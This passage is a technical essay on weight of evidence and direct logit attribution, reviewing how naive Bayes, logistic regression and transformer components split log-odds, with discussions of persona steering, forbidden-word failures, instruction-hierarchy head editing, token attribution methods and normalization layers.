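$$\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(x-\frac{\mu_1+\mu_0}{2}\right)$$

Suppose that flu patients have an average temperature of 38.5°C and other patients 37.5°C, with a standard deviation of 0.5°C in both groups. The weight of evidence for flu is then 4 nats for each degree above 38°C. A reading of 38.5°C gives 2 nats for flu, 37.5°C gives 2 nats against it, and 38°C gives no evidence either way.

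*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) takes such weights directly from a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier for breast tumors and combines its 30 measurements into ten groups, such as area and concavity. The classifier labeled one tumor malignant because concavity and compactness counted very strongly in favor, although the prior log-odds, the radius and the area all counted slightly against.

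Logistic regression produces a sum that looks the same:

$$\log\frac{P(H\mid x)}{P(\neg H\mid x)}=w_0+\sum_i w_i x_i$$

Logistic regression learns the coefficients $w_i$ and the intercept $w_0$ that make the known labels most probable given the features, without estimating how common a feature is in either class. The appendix to *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* derives that the weight of evidence of all the features together is the log-odds minus the prior log-odds. The model does not determine a unique weight for a single feature. The simplest way to get one is to assume that $w_0$ is the prior log-odds and $w_ix_i$ is the weight of feature $i$.

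That assumption requires features to be independent within each class, as naive Bayes does, and a value of zero to be uninformative, which is false for many features. In the temperature example, logistic regression with enough data would find the correct coefficient of 4 per degree. For a patient at 38.5°C, coefficient times feature is therefore 154 nats. The intercept includes an offsetting −152 nats, so the explanation doesn't show the real weight of 2 nats. In Fahrenheit, the same reading would get a bar of 225 nats.

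A yes-or-no feature coded as 1 and 0 has a less obvious version of this problem. For example, the witness identifies a guilty suspect with probability 0.8 and an innocent one with probability 0.2, so an identification has a weight of 1.39 nats and a failure to identify has a weight of −1.39. Logistic regression reproduces the difference between them with a coefficient of 2.77, so an identification gets a bar of 2.77 and a failure gets a bar of zero. These bars fail Turing's check, because the average factor for an innocent suspect is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4 when it should be 1. Coding the feature as +1 and −1 fixes this particular case because the two weights are equal and opposite.

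### One feature entered twice

Suppose a clerk enters the witness's answer in two columns of the database. When the witness identifies the suspect, naive Bayes adds 1.39 nats for each column, as if two witnesses had made the identification. With even prior odds, it computes a 94 percent probability of guilt in cases where only 80 percent of suspects are guilty.

Logistic regression, with answers coded as +1 and −1, gets the 80 percent right. The two columns are always equal, so only the sum of their coefficients affects the predictions, and training brings that sum to 1.39. The split is arbitrary, since coefficients of 1.39 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 0.69 and 0.69, or 5 and −3.61. Programmers often add a small penalty on the squares of the coefficients, which is smallest for the equal split.

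The coefficients still differ from the witnesses' weights if the second witness copies the first witness only half the time. The data then determine the coefficients uniquely, whereas perfect copying leaves the split between them arbitrary.

| Two identifications (nats) | First term | Second term | Total | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer entered twice, naive Bayes | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 1.39 |
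| Same answer entered twice, logistic regression with a small penalty | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Half-time copier, naive Bayes | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 1.79 |
| Half-time copier, logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Each identification is worth 1.39 nats by itself, but the half-time copier's is worth only 0.41 when heard after the first. Naive Bayes gives each identification its correct individual weight, but the sum is too high. Logistic regression gets the right total by assigning each identification 0.90, the average of 1.39 and 0.41, which has no simple interpretation as the weight of either witness's evidence. Neither model can handle the two bits that are informative only as a pair, because both would give each bit a term of zero.

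This bears on the fifth premise because the last step of a language model is a logistic regression with many outputs, applied to the normalized final vector. Pretraining scores the model on the probability it gives to the next token, which depends on the logits and not on how they are split among the components. If two heads respond to the same feature of the question, training pushes their combined contribution toward the right value, but it doesn't push either head's bar to match the weight of evidence of that head's output alone.

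### Explaining a classifier by ruling out classes

Most classifiers are not naive Bayes, and many have more than two classes. In the 2021 paper, the team behind the breast-tumor example, joined by Harmanpreet Kaur, described a general procedure for such cases. They illustrate it with a model that has diagnosed flu.

1. Start with the full list of possible classes and choose a subset to keep, which must contain the predicted class. A doctor might keep the viral diseases and rule out the bacterial ones. Where no natural grouping exists, a search picks the subset with the greatest weight of evidence in its favor, minus a penalty for straying far from half of the list.
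2. Compute the prior log-odds of the kept classes against the rejected ones.
3. Sort the features into groups, such as related symptoms or patches of an image, and put the groups in some order.
4. Give each group its weight conditional on the groups already counted, and add up the weights.
5. Show the user the prior log-odds, the total and the larger weights, then return to the first step with only the kept classes. Stop when the predicted class is the only one left.

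Halving the list each time means that about ten rounds are enough for a thousand classes. If $U$ is the set of kept classes, $R$ the set of rejected ones and $x_{S_i}$ the features in group $i$, the weight in the fourth step is

$$\log\frac{P(x_{S_i}\mid x_{S_1},\dots,x_{S_{i-1}},\,y\in U)}{P(x_{S_i}\mid x_{S_1},\dots,x_{S_{i-1}},\,y\in R)}$$

This is the chain rule, so the weights add up exactly, but each weight depends on the order chosen for the features. The paper suggests using any known independence among the features to choose the order, and otherwise ordering them at random or by the size of their weights.

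The probabilities are hard to get because a neural network that maps symptoms to diagnoses contains no estimate of how common a symptom is among flu patients. The procedure therefore fits a second model, once and in advance, to estimate how the features are distributed within each class. In their earlier paper, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues used a neural density model for this purpose, with a network that classifies handwritten digits. They could then show which square patches of an image favored "4 or 9" over "3 or 7".

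The second model learns from the classifier's predictions, not the true labels, so its weights measure evidence about those predictions, which can differ greatly from evidence about the patient. For example, a crude classifier might predict flu whenever the temperature is above 38°C. A reading of 38.5°C never occurs among the patients it classifies as healthy, so the exact weight of that reading for a flu prediction is infinite. The reading's weight for the patient actually having flu is still 2 nats.

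The same thing happens with any classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. A perfect second model would assign an infinite total weight to every prediction. The totals are finite because the analyst chose to fit smooth distributions, and they need not match the classifier's own log-odds. One remedy would be to count each training input toward every class in proportion to the probability the classifier gives that class. With a perfect fit, the prior log-odds and the weights would then sum to the classifier's log-odds.

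### The experiments and the assumption they share

Estimating a full conditional distribution is hard when there are many features, so the authors fall back on treating the features as independent within each class and fitting a Gaussian naive Bayes model to the predictions. They tested the accuracy of this method on a classifier that was itself Gaussian naive Bayes, so they knew the true weights. They trained the classifier on 1,000 artificial data points, fitted the second model to samples of varying size, and compared estimated with true weights on ten test inputs. The estimates improved with more samples and got gradually worse with more features.

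That comparison tests only for sampling error, because the classifier and the second model make the same independence assumption. According to the paper, the error from a wrong assumption was not measured. If the data had included the clerk's duplicated column, both models would have counted it twice and still agreed perfectly.

They also tested how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, comparing weights of evidence with LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. On all but one of a set of standard datasets, the sensitivity of the weights of evidence was, on average, at least as close to the level they considered ideal as that of the other two methods. This result has little bearing on whether the weights are correct, because a method can double-count a feature and still give stable weights.

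Comparing sets of classes also runs into Johnson's problem with more than two hypotheses. Even if naive Bayes is exactly right for each class, adding the separate weights is generally wrong for "viral against bacterial", because one symptom is a clue to which viral disease the patient has. The sum is right when a round compares one class with one other, which may happen only in the last round. Conditional weights would avoid the error, but the naive Bayes approximation replaces them with separate ones.

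Comparing the procedure's total with the classifier's own log-odds, as Gao and Gao did for their chart of components, could reveal both kinds of mistake. Neither published experiment includes this comparison.

Ten machine-learning practitioners with one to twenty years of experience took part in the user study. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated their familiarity with weight of evidence at 0.9 on average and with log-odds ratios at 3.2. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, they used the tool to answer questions about a model that sorts news articles into six categories from 59 features.

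Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior class probabilities. The group spent a third of its tutorial time on that topic, and most ended up ignoring the priors or misusing them. They still answered later questions for which the priors mattered, perhaps because the tool displayed the class probabilities. Two gave wrong answers after confusing a negative weight with a negative feature value. Seven accurately answered the questions that required following the sequence of ruled-out classes.

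Ten people are too few for statistics, as the paper acknowledges. Still, the trouble with priors is relevant to charts of direct contributions, which don't show priors separately. If practitioners neglect a prior that has its own labeled bar, they are unlikely to allow for one that is spread over the components.

### Later uses of the method

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) used the weights as an aid to human decisions. Participants judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as its age and location. One group saw the weights for and against all three answers but not the model's prediction. This group made better decisions than people who saw a recommendation with its weights. They followed the model's mistakes less often, but rejected its correct answers slightly more often. The weights came from Gaussian naive Bayes,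 and the total adds up each feature's weight for one price class against the other two combined. With three classes, that sum is inexact for Johnson's reason, even if a house's age is independent of its location.

For images, *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) replaced the last layer of networks that classify skin lesions with a weight-of-evidence layer. The new layer works on a few visual concepts, and its weights of evidence produce the diagnosis instead of approximating it afterward. With eight automatically discovered concepts, one such model had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 80.6, compared with 80.3 for the original network.

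The new layer is still a naive Bayes method. Another version uses named concepts, including both "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks", which can hardly be independent. It scored 79.5 on the same network. Double counting often exaggerates the winning class's lead without changing which class wins, so good classification doesn't show that the weights are the right size.

*Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman et al., 2024) applies weight of evidence to programs that infer where someone is heading from their movements. In its worked example, four successive moves by an agent crossing a grid receive scores of 0.28, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.85 in favor of one destination over another. Each score is the log-odds between the destinations after all the moves so far, so the scores appear to be running totals. The destinations were equally likely beforehand,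 so the moves themselves added 0.28, 0.23, 0.18 and 0.16. The program cites the last move as the main reason because it has the highest score, although the first move added the most.

In one study, 280 participants predicted where a suspicious ship was going. Those who saw a program's prediction with a plain-language explanation based on the highest-scoring observations seem to have accepted the program's mistakes more often than those who saw the prediction alone. Adding a description of what the ship would have done if it had another destination reduced this effect. The house-price study found less over-reliance, but its participants who saw all the weights did not see a prediction.

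Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, used a different hypothesis, that a given set of features is the important one. LIME relies on random sampling and can pick different features each time it runs. They ran it repeatedly on one input, counted how often it selected that set, and converted that frequency into a weight for the hypothesis. If every run agrees, the weight is infinite. SHAP, which is nearly deterministic, got an infinite weight for its own average answer on all 50 test cases in two of four datasets. An explainer that made the same mistake every time would also get an infinite weight, so this weight measures the explainer's consistency rather than the evidence behind the classifier's decision.

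### Adding evidence to a prompt

With a language model, an experimenter can add evidence to the prompt and measure how far the log-odds move. Bigelow and colleagues did this in their persona experiments and also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state at one layer. They made the vector by subtracting the average state on one set of texts from the average state on a contrasting set. They tested 25 different numbers of examples, from none to 128, in combination with 33 steering strengths, and drew 100 random prompts for each combination.

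If $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ the strength of steering, their model of the log-odds of the persona is

$$b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+a\,m$$

The constants $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the curve to the results. The formula implies that a given amount of steering adds the same number of nats whether the prompt contains two examples or a hundred. It also implies that steering toward the persona reduces the number of examples needed to make the persona more likely than not. The predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones.

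The sum of context and steering also predicted probabilities accurately in other models. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted a persona after only a few examples. The correlation was 0.96 in a more neutral task, where the examples taught the model to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. It fell to 0.87 for traits the model was already likely to express, such as an interest in science.

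Additivity failed under strong steering. The effect of steering followed the expected curve up to strengths of about 1.5 or 3, depending on the persona. At higher strengths, the probability of the persona's answer eventually drifted toward one half, even in prompts with very many examples. Log-odds that should have been large returned to about zero, so the extra steering also wiped out the effect of the examples. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

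Bigelow and colleagues built in the exponent $1-\alpha$ on $N$ because earlier work had found that each further example adds less to the log-odds. With $\alpha=0.5$, for instance, the first 16 examples would add as much as the next 48. The examples' contributions therefore don't form a simple sum as in naive Bayes, where each example has a fixed weight and the log-odds rise in a straight line with $N$.

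Diminishing returns can be correct. Suppose the persona always gives the matching answer, while the alternative is some character who gives it at an unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first matching answer is worth log 2, or 0.69 nats. But a run of matches also suggests that the unknown character usually matches, so the tenth is worth only log(11/10), or 0.10 nats. Ten answers together are worth log 11, or 2.40 nats, whereas the simple sum would give 6.93. Under the chain rule, the curve therefore flattens whenever the alternative is this vague. Mohammadpour and Franke can calculate the correct likelihood ratio for their artificial causes, but nobody can do so for a persona, so it is unknown whether Llama's curve flattens by the right amount.

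Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the model's prior and examples as evidence. This is reasonable, since the same vector is added whatever the prompt is. But the fitted curve would be identical if steering were treated as one more independent piece of evidence, because that would also shift the log-odds by a constant.

The high correlations are also easier to achieve than they look. They compare probabilities, and near 0 and 100 percent even a large error in log-odds barely changes the probability. The curve was fitted to averages over prompts, so it may not describe any single prompt. If half the prompts have log-odds of 3 and half have log-odds of 0, the average probability is 73 percent, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.98, although the average log-odds are 1.5. Every example in the persona prompts supported the persona, so the experiment doesn't test whether a contrary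 example would subtract what a supporting one adds.

A prompt that repeats the same example ten times would match the clerk's duplicated column more closely. We can't tell from a curve fitted to varied examples whether a language model would ignore the nine extra copies, as it should, or count them in full, as naive Bayes would.

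## Splitting a transformer's log-odds among its components

Measuring how far the log-odds move when examples are added to a prompt doesn't show which parts of the network move them. Direct logit attribution, the method behind charts of direct contributions, shows this exactly for the last step of the computation.

### Deriving the sum

After the last layer, the residual stream at the final position is a sum of vectors:

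$$r = x_0 + \sum_c x_c + b$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding of the prompt's last token, $x_c$ is the output of component $c$ (a head or an MLP layer), and $b$ collects the constant vectors, or biases, that some models add in every layer. Write $s$ for the root mean square of $r$, $g$ for the final normalization's learned gain and $u_i$ for the unembedding direction of token $i$. That token's logit is

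$$z_i = u_i\cdot\frac{g\odot r}{s}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Subtracting the logit of answer $B$ from the logit of answer $A$ gives

$$z_A-z_B=\frac{d\cdot x_0}{s}+\sum_c\frac{d\cdot x_c}{s}+\frac{d\cdot b}{s},\qquad d=g\odot(u_A-u_B)$$

Each term is a direct contribution. The formula is a sum only because it treats $s$ as a fixed number, although the model computes $s$ from every component's output. The total is exact because $s$ is the value the model used on this prompt.

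LayerNorm's mean subtraction can be split among the components by subtracting each component's own mean, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The learned offset adds one more constant term. Many recent models have few such constants. Ferrando and colleagues note in their primer that Llama, PaLM and OLMo leave biases out of their layers, so the embedding is the only term that does not come from a head or an MLP layer.

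Suppose a network completes "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy", "Spain" or "Rome". Its residual stream has three entries. The first raises the logits of countries, the second raises those of words related to the Colosseum, and the third affects none of the three answers. The unembedding directions are therefore (1, 1, 0) for "Italy", (1, 0, 0) for "Spain" and (0, 1, 0) for "Rome". All gains are 1. The final vector is (5, 7, 1), whose root mean square is 5, so each contribution is a dot product divided by 5.

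| Term | Output | Logit of "Italy" | "Italy" against "Spain" | "Italy" against "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "of" | (−1, 0, 2) | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Head 1 | (4, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Head 2 | (0, 6, −1) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| MLP layer | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bias | (1, 1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | (5, 7, 1) | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The network prefers "Italy" to "Spain" by odds of about 4 to 1, and to "Rome" by 2.7 to 1.

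### The choice of the other answer

Both comparisons in the table are correct, but the contributions differ greatly between them, even though they describe the same run. Head 2 contributes nearly all of the log-odds for "Italy" over "Spain". When the alternative is "Rome", head 2 contributes nothing, head 1 contributes most of the log-odds, and the MLP layer's contribution changes from negative to positive. Which head made the network choose "Italy" therefore depends on the alternative being compared.

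The bars for the single logit of "Italy" are partly arbitrary, although they seem to avoid this problem. Adding the same vector to every token's unembedding direction shifts all the logits equally, so the probabilities do not change. In the example, adding (−1, 0, 0) to the three directions lowers every logit by 1.0. Head 1's contribution to the logit of "Italy" falls from 1.0 to 0.2, but the bars in the two comparison columns stay the same.

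A common way to remove the arbitrary shift is to center the logits by subtracting the average logit of the whole vocabulary. For "Italy", this gives 0.8, the average of its log-odds against every token, counting itself as zero. However, this average gives a serious rival like "Spain" the same weight as a fragment of computer code.

So an analyst has to choose a contrast, and a narrow one leaves out part of the behavior. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) makes this criticism of a well-known study in which GPT-2 completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Mary's logit minus John's shows how the model picks between the names, but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

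### Additive recall of facts

Chughtai and colleagues therefore compared the correct answer with many wrong ones of both kinds, such as other countries and other facts about the Colosseum. They ran Pythia-2.8b, an open language model, on 106 prompts covering ten relations, including "plays the sport of" and "has the capital city of". They used centered logits to measure the contributions.

They also split each head's contribution according to the position the head read from. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so they could separate the part that came from the subject, "The Colosseum", from the part that came from the relation, "is in the country of". If the subject contributed more than ten times as much as the relation, they called the head a subject head. Relation heads have the opposite ratio, and mixed heads fall in between. They admit that the cutoff is somewhat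 arbitrary.

Across all prompts, subject heads contributed 18 percent of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLP layers 30 percent. These percentages exclude several components that lowered that logit, so they are shares of the support for the answer rather than of the net result. Cutting off any one of the four groups from the logits made the model's predictions worse on every tabulated relation.

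Relation heads and MLP layers raised the logits of many countries by similar amounts, whichever landmark was in the prompt. Most of that contribution would cancel in a chart of "Italy" against "Spain". Subject heads raised the logits of facts about the subject even when those facts were irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one subject head substantially raised "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

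A naive Bayes classifier would do the same, even though it looks like a mistake. It would independently give "basketball" a positive weight for the name and a negative weight for the relation, and the right answer would win because it scores well on both. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that models generally combine several simple circuits in this way. Their results therefore give some support to the idea that a model adds up separate clues. They don't show whether each clue gets the right number of nats, because nobody calculated how much evidence the name or the relation provides.

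### Bias terms and prior log-odds

In naive Bayes, the constant term is the prior log-odds. If a transformer's bias terms played the same role, a chart of direct contributions could show the prior as a separate bar.

A toy example in the same paper seems to support this. A network decides whether a whole number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the log-odds of "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant bias subtracts 1.5. One whole number in six is divisible by 6, so the prior log-odds are log(1/5), or −1.61, which is close to the bias of −1.5.

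The match is a coincidence. The bias works as a threshold, and any value between −1 and −2 would classify every number correctly. When neither circuit responds, as with the number 5, the log-odds equal the bias, although the correct log-odds for 5 are minus infinity.

Even in a well-calibrated network, the bias terms need not contain the prior. If an attention head adds roughly the same vector on every prompt, that vector acts as a constant but is counted in the head's bar. Moving it into the bias would change the bars for the head and the bias without changing the model's behavior.

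An analyst could try to fix this by subtracting each component's average contribution over a reference set of prompts and adding the averages together as one baseline bar. That bar would equal the model's average log-odds, which generally differ from the prior log-odds. For example, suppose the prior odds are even, and a test is positive in half the cases where a hypothesis is true and in 1 percent of those where it is false. The correct log-odds are 3.91 after a positive result and −0.68 after a negative one, so their average over all cases is 0.49, while the prior log-odds are zero.

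Biases in earlier layers raise another difficulty, because later layers process them along with everything else. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) tracks these constants through the network and collects their effects in a single cumulative term. But the attention weights and normalization scales applied to the constants depend on the prompt. The cumulative term therefore varies with the evidence in the prompt, although a prior should not depend on that evidence.

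The embedding term may be a better candidate for the prior. Elhage and colleagues showed that the direct path from embedding to logits can represent how often one token follows another. In the Colosseum example, this term would reflect which words usually follow "of". That is a sensible starting point before adding evidence from the rest of the prompt, although it already uses the last word as evidence. If a model has no biases, any prior it has must be in this term or in the contributions of the heads and MLP layers.

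### Layers, heads, neurons and features

The total also stays the same when the analyst uses larger or smaller pieces, but the chart may give a different impression. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons, each of which multiplies a fixed vector by its activation. If the layer in the Colosseum example has two neurons with outputs (3, 2, 0) and (−2, −3, 0), they add up to its output of (1, −1, 0). Against "Spain", the first neuron contributes +0.4 and the second −0.6. These contributions mostly cancel, so a chart of whole layers shows only a small bar of −0.2.

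A head's contribution can be split further by the part of the prompt it comes from. In Chughtai and colleagues' results, one head in layer 22 of Pythia adds 1.46 to the logit of "football" after "Tom Brady plays the sport of". About 0.89 comes from the name and 0.56 from the words for the relation. For Michael Jordan and "basketball", the same head adds nearly the same amount, 1.43, but only 0.40 comes from the name. A chart with one bar per head would not show this difference.

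Comparisons between components also depend on this choice. The elliptic-curve study's ratio between an MLP layer and an attention head compares all the neurons in the MLP layer with just one of several heads in an attention layer. The ratio might be quite different if each neuron had its own bar, or if all the heads shared one.

These units are nested, so the bars for the neurons add up to the bar for their layer. Learned features, by contrast, come from a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, which researchers train to approximate internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. An exact chart therefore needs an extra bar for the approximation error. Two dictionaries can also divide the same vector differently. The sum alone can't determine which is better, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to any given vector, such as (1, −1, 0).

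### A forbidden word

Two studies from 2026 use direct logit attribution to examine cases where models fail to follow instructions. Both are limited because they explain a single logit without comparing it to the logit of an alternative.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word completion, such as "The capital of France is", each with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. In 40,000 answers sampled with the instruction, the model used the forbidden word 5 percent of the time when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and 44 percent of the time when it was at least 0.8.

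Rana then compared successes and failures among the prompts in the upper group. Without the ban, the contributions of the two groups were nearly identical. With it, they separated in the last six layers, most clearly in the final one:

| With the ban in place | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| MLP contribution in the last layer | +9.7 | +12.4 |
| Attention contribution in the last layer | −1.2 | −0.8 |
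| Final probability of the forbidden word | 0.22 | 0.86 |

The bars add up to the forbidden word's logit, and a failure is by definition a prompt where the model prefers that word, so some bars were almost certain to be higher in the failures. The attribution also locates the difference, which could have been spread over all 28 layers or come mainly from attention.

The size of the difference is harder to interpret. If the last MLP layer raised every word's logit by 2.7 more in failures than in successes, the gap between +9.7 and +12.4 would have no effect on the answer. The final probabilities confirm that the forbidden word was more likely relative to other words in failures, but they don't show how much of the MLP layer's extra contribution those other words also received. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their own study of forbidden words by measuring log-odds against the rest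 of the vocabulary. Comparing the forbidden word with the model's best permitted answer would also avoid it.

When Rana restored the final layer's residual stream from the run without the ban, the forbidden word's probability rose by 0.38 in successful cases, so the late layers carry the instruction's effect. Replacing a single layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10.

### Conflicting instructions

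A chatbot's operator can set rules in a "system" message that should override what the user asks. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, studied prompts in which the two conflict, such as when the operator asks for English and the user for French. For the first token of the model's response, such as "Je", they calculated how much each attention head contributed to the token's logit from the operator's instruction and from the user's.

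They flagged every head where the user's share was larger by more than a small margin. In those heads, they took the stored vectors that later tokens read from the prompt and multiplied the system instruction's by 3.5 and the user instruction's by 0.25. On one set of conflicts, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system message from 6.8 to 83.5 percent. Across three models with up to 70 billion parameters, obedience rose from below 18 percent to between 70 and 92 percent. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message instead never raised obedience above 32 percent and hardly changed the pattern of flagged heads.

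These are large improvements, but the attribution accounts for little of the gain in obedience. When Zeng and colleagues edited every head instead of only the flagged ones, obedience was 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points higher in four settings. Choosing heads helped mainly by reducing a side effect, in which the model fell into repeating itself. This happened in 0.02 percent of answers with the flagged heads edited and 0.29 percent with all of them edited. Editing the flagged heads also worked at least as well as editing randomly chosen heads or the heads the rule had passed over.

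The rule depends on the arbitrary part of a single logit. Adding the same vector to every unembedding direction doesn't change the model's behavior, but it can change the two shares by different amounts and so change which heads the rule flags. A head may also raise "Je" along with every other way of starting a sentence, including "I", without favoring French over English. Using the logit of "Je" minus the logit of "I" would solve both problems and would measure how far each instruction moves the choice between French and English.

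### From components back to the words of the prompt

Zeng and colleagues treat what a head reads at a word's position as that word's influence. This can be wrong in late layers, because earlier heads have already moved information between positions. Chughtai and colleagues found a clear case in the larger Pythia-6.9b. One head read only from "plays the sport of", yet it favored "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When they blocked earlier heads from carrying information from the player's name to those words, the preference for the right sport disappeared. A chart by position would have attributed the name's effect to "plays the sport of".

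In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) correct for such mixing with ALTI-Logit. At each layer, they estimate what share of every position's vector came from each position in the layer below, with the shares adding up to 1. Multiplying the tables of shares for successive layers gives each original word's share of every vector. They then divide each position's contribution to the logit among the original words according to these shares. In their illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it receives 5 + 1 = 6.

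The weakness is that a word's share of a vector may differ from its share of the vector's effect. For example, half of the first vector may come from "upon" while the part that raises the logit comes entirely from another word. The method also does not divide the MLP layers' contributions at the final position among the words, so the words' scores do not add up to the whole logit difference.

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on choices where grammar determines the relevant word. For example, the subject of the sentence decides between "has" and "have". On GPT-2 and other small models, ALTI-Logit ranked the relevant word higher than did methods based on gradients or on deleting words from the prompt. A simpler version that ignores mixing did about equally well, except when the relevant word was far from the verb. The researchers assumed that the model relies on the grammatically relevant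 word. They dropped two sets of sentences because many contained a second clue, such as "many" before a plural noun, that the model could have used instead.

Other methods carry a separate vector for each word through the whole network and keep the sum exact at every layer. They fix the attention weights and normalization scales at their values from the real run, so only the neurons are hard to split. A neuron applies a curved function to its total input, so there is no single correct way to divide its output among the words that supplied the input.

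Oh and Schuler replace a neuron's activation curve with its tangent at the actual input. Each word receives the slope times its own part of the input, and the remainder goes into the cumulative bias term. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the neuron's real output into positive shares by applying softmax to the words' parts of the input.

The two rules can give very different results. For example, if a neuron passes on the sum of its inputs unchanged when that sum is positive, and it receives +3 from one word, −1 from a second and 0 from a third, its output is 2.

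| Part of the input | Credit under the tangent rule | Credit under the softmax rule |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | +3 | +1.87 |
| −1 | −1 | +0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.09 |
| Total | 2 | 2 |

Both columns are exact. But under the softmax rule, the word that reduced the neuron's output gets positive credit, and the irrelevant word gets even more. If the prompt contained a hundred irrelevant words instead of one, together they would receive 83 percent of the output.

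In Hong and colleagues' own tests, DePass still picked out important words well. With Llama-2-13b, removing the words it scored highest lowered the probability of the right answer more than removing those chosen by gradient or attention methods. They also used it to find misleading words in prompts containing false information, which had cut Llama-2-7b's accuracy on one set of facts from 57.5 percent to 10.2 percent. Masking the words DePass identified as misleading raised accuracy to 43.1 percent, compared with 25.7 percent for an earlier method. The earlier method did better for two Qwen models on a second set of questions.

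Fixing the attention weights has its own drawback, because a word can matter by directing attention to other words. The word "country" may cause a head to read from "Colosseum", but a method that fixes the weights leaves this effect out of the score for "country". In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) try to include such effects. They start with the answer's unembedding direction at the top of the network and work downward. At each layer, they work out which direction in the input would have pushed the output toward the answer, both through the content that heads and neurons pass on and through the attention weights and gates that control how much is passed on. A word's score is its embedding projected onto the direction they obtain at the bottom of the network.

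They compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by erasing the highest-scoring words and, separately, erasing all the others. If a method is good, the right answer should be improbable in the first case and probable in the second. The scores below are the difference between the two, averaged over different numbers of words.

| Method | Short factual prompts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
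|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Average attention weights | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Target propagation came first on all three, and it was about 40 times faster than DePass on the passages. DePass did worse than plain attention weights throughout, and worse than chance on film reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words. This may be partly because DePass gives credit to irrelevant words, though Jantsch and colleagues did not test that. Erasing words produces inputs unlike those the model saw in training, so the scores are only a rough guide to what the model does with normal text.

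However, the scores from target propagation, the winning method, do not sum exactly to the logit. On a measure of this mismatch, where zero is perfect, it scored 0.73 and a standard gradient method scored 1.01. Target propagation's scores also depend on how much weight it gives to content versus control. Jantsch and colleagues weighted the two equally, but found that the method ranked words best with 50 to 70 percent of the weight on content, and heads and neurons best with about 20 percent.

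They also acknowledge that explaining a single logit misses components that help an answer by suppressing its rivals. Starting from the difference between two unembedding directions would include the suppression of one named rival, but it would not restore the exact sum. An analyst who wants to know which words led a model to answer "Yes" must therefore still choose between scores that add up to the log-odds and scores that do better in tests that erase words.

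## How normalization layers make components depend on one another

Direct logit attribution treats the scale $s$ of the final normalization as fixed, but the network computes $s$ from the outputs of all the components. Any component can therefore change another's contribution by changing $s$, which contradicts the second premise, that each term depends only on its own component.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

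The older form of normalization, LayerNorm, turns a vector $r$ with $n$ entries into

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(r)=g\odot\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac1n\sum_i r_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i (r_i-\mu)^2+\varepsilon}$$

RMSNorm, the form in Llama and many other recent models, leaves out the mean and the offset:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(r)=g\odot\frac{r}{s},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+\varepsilon}$$

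Here $g$ is the learned gain, $\beta$ the learned offset, and $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Of the steps in layer normalization, only the division complicates a sum over components. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the weights of neighboring layers can absorb the mean subtraction, the gain and the offset. They can't absorb the division, because the divisor changes with the prompt and the position.

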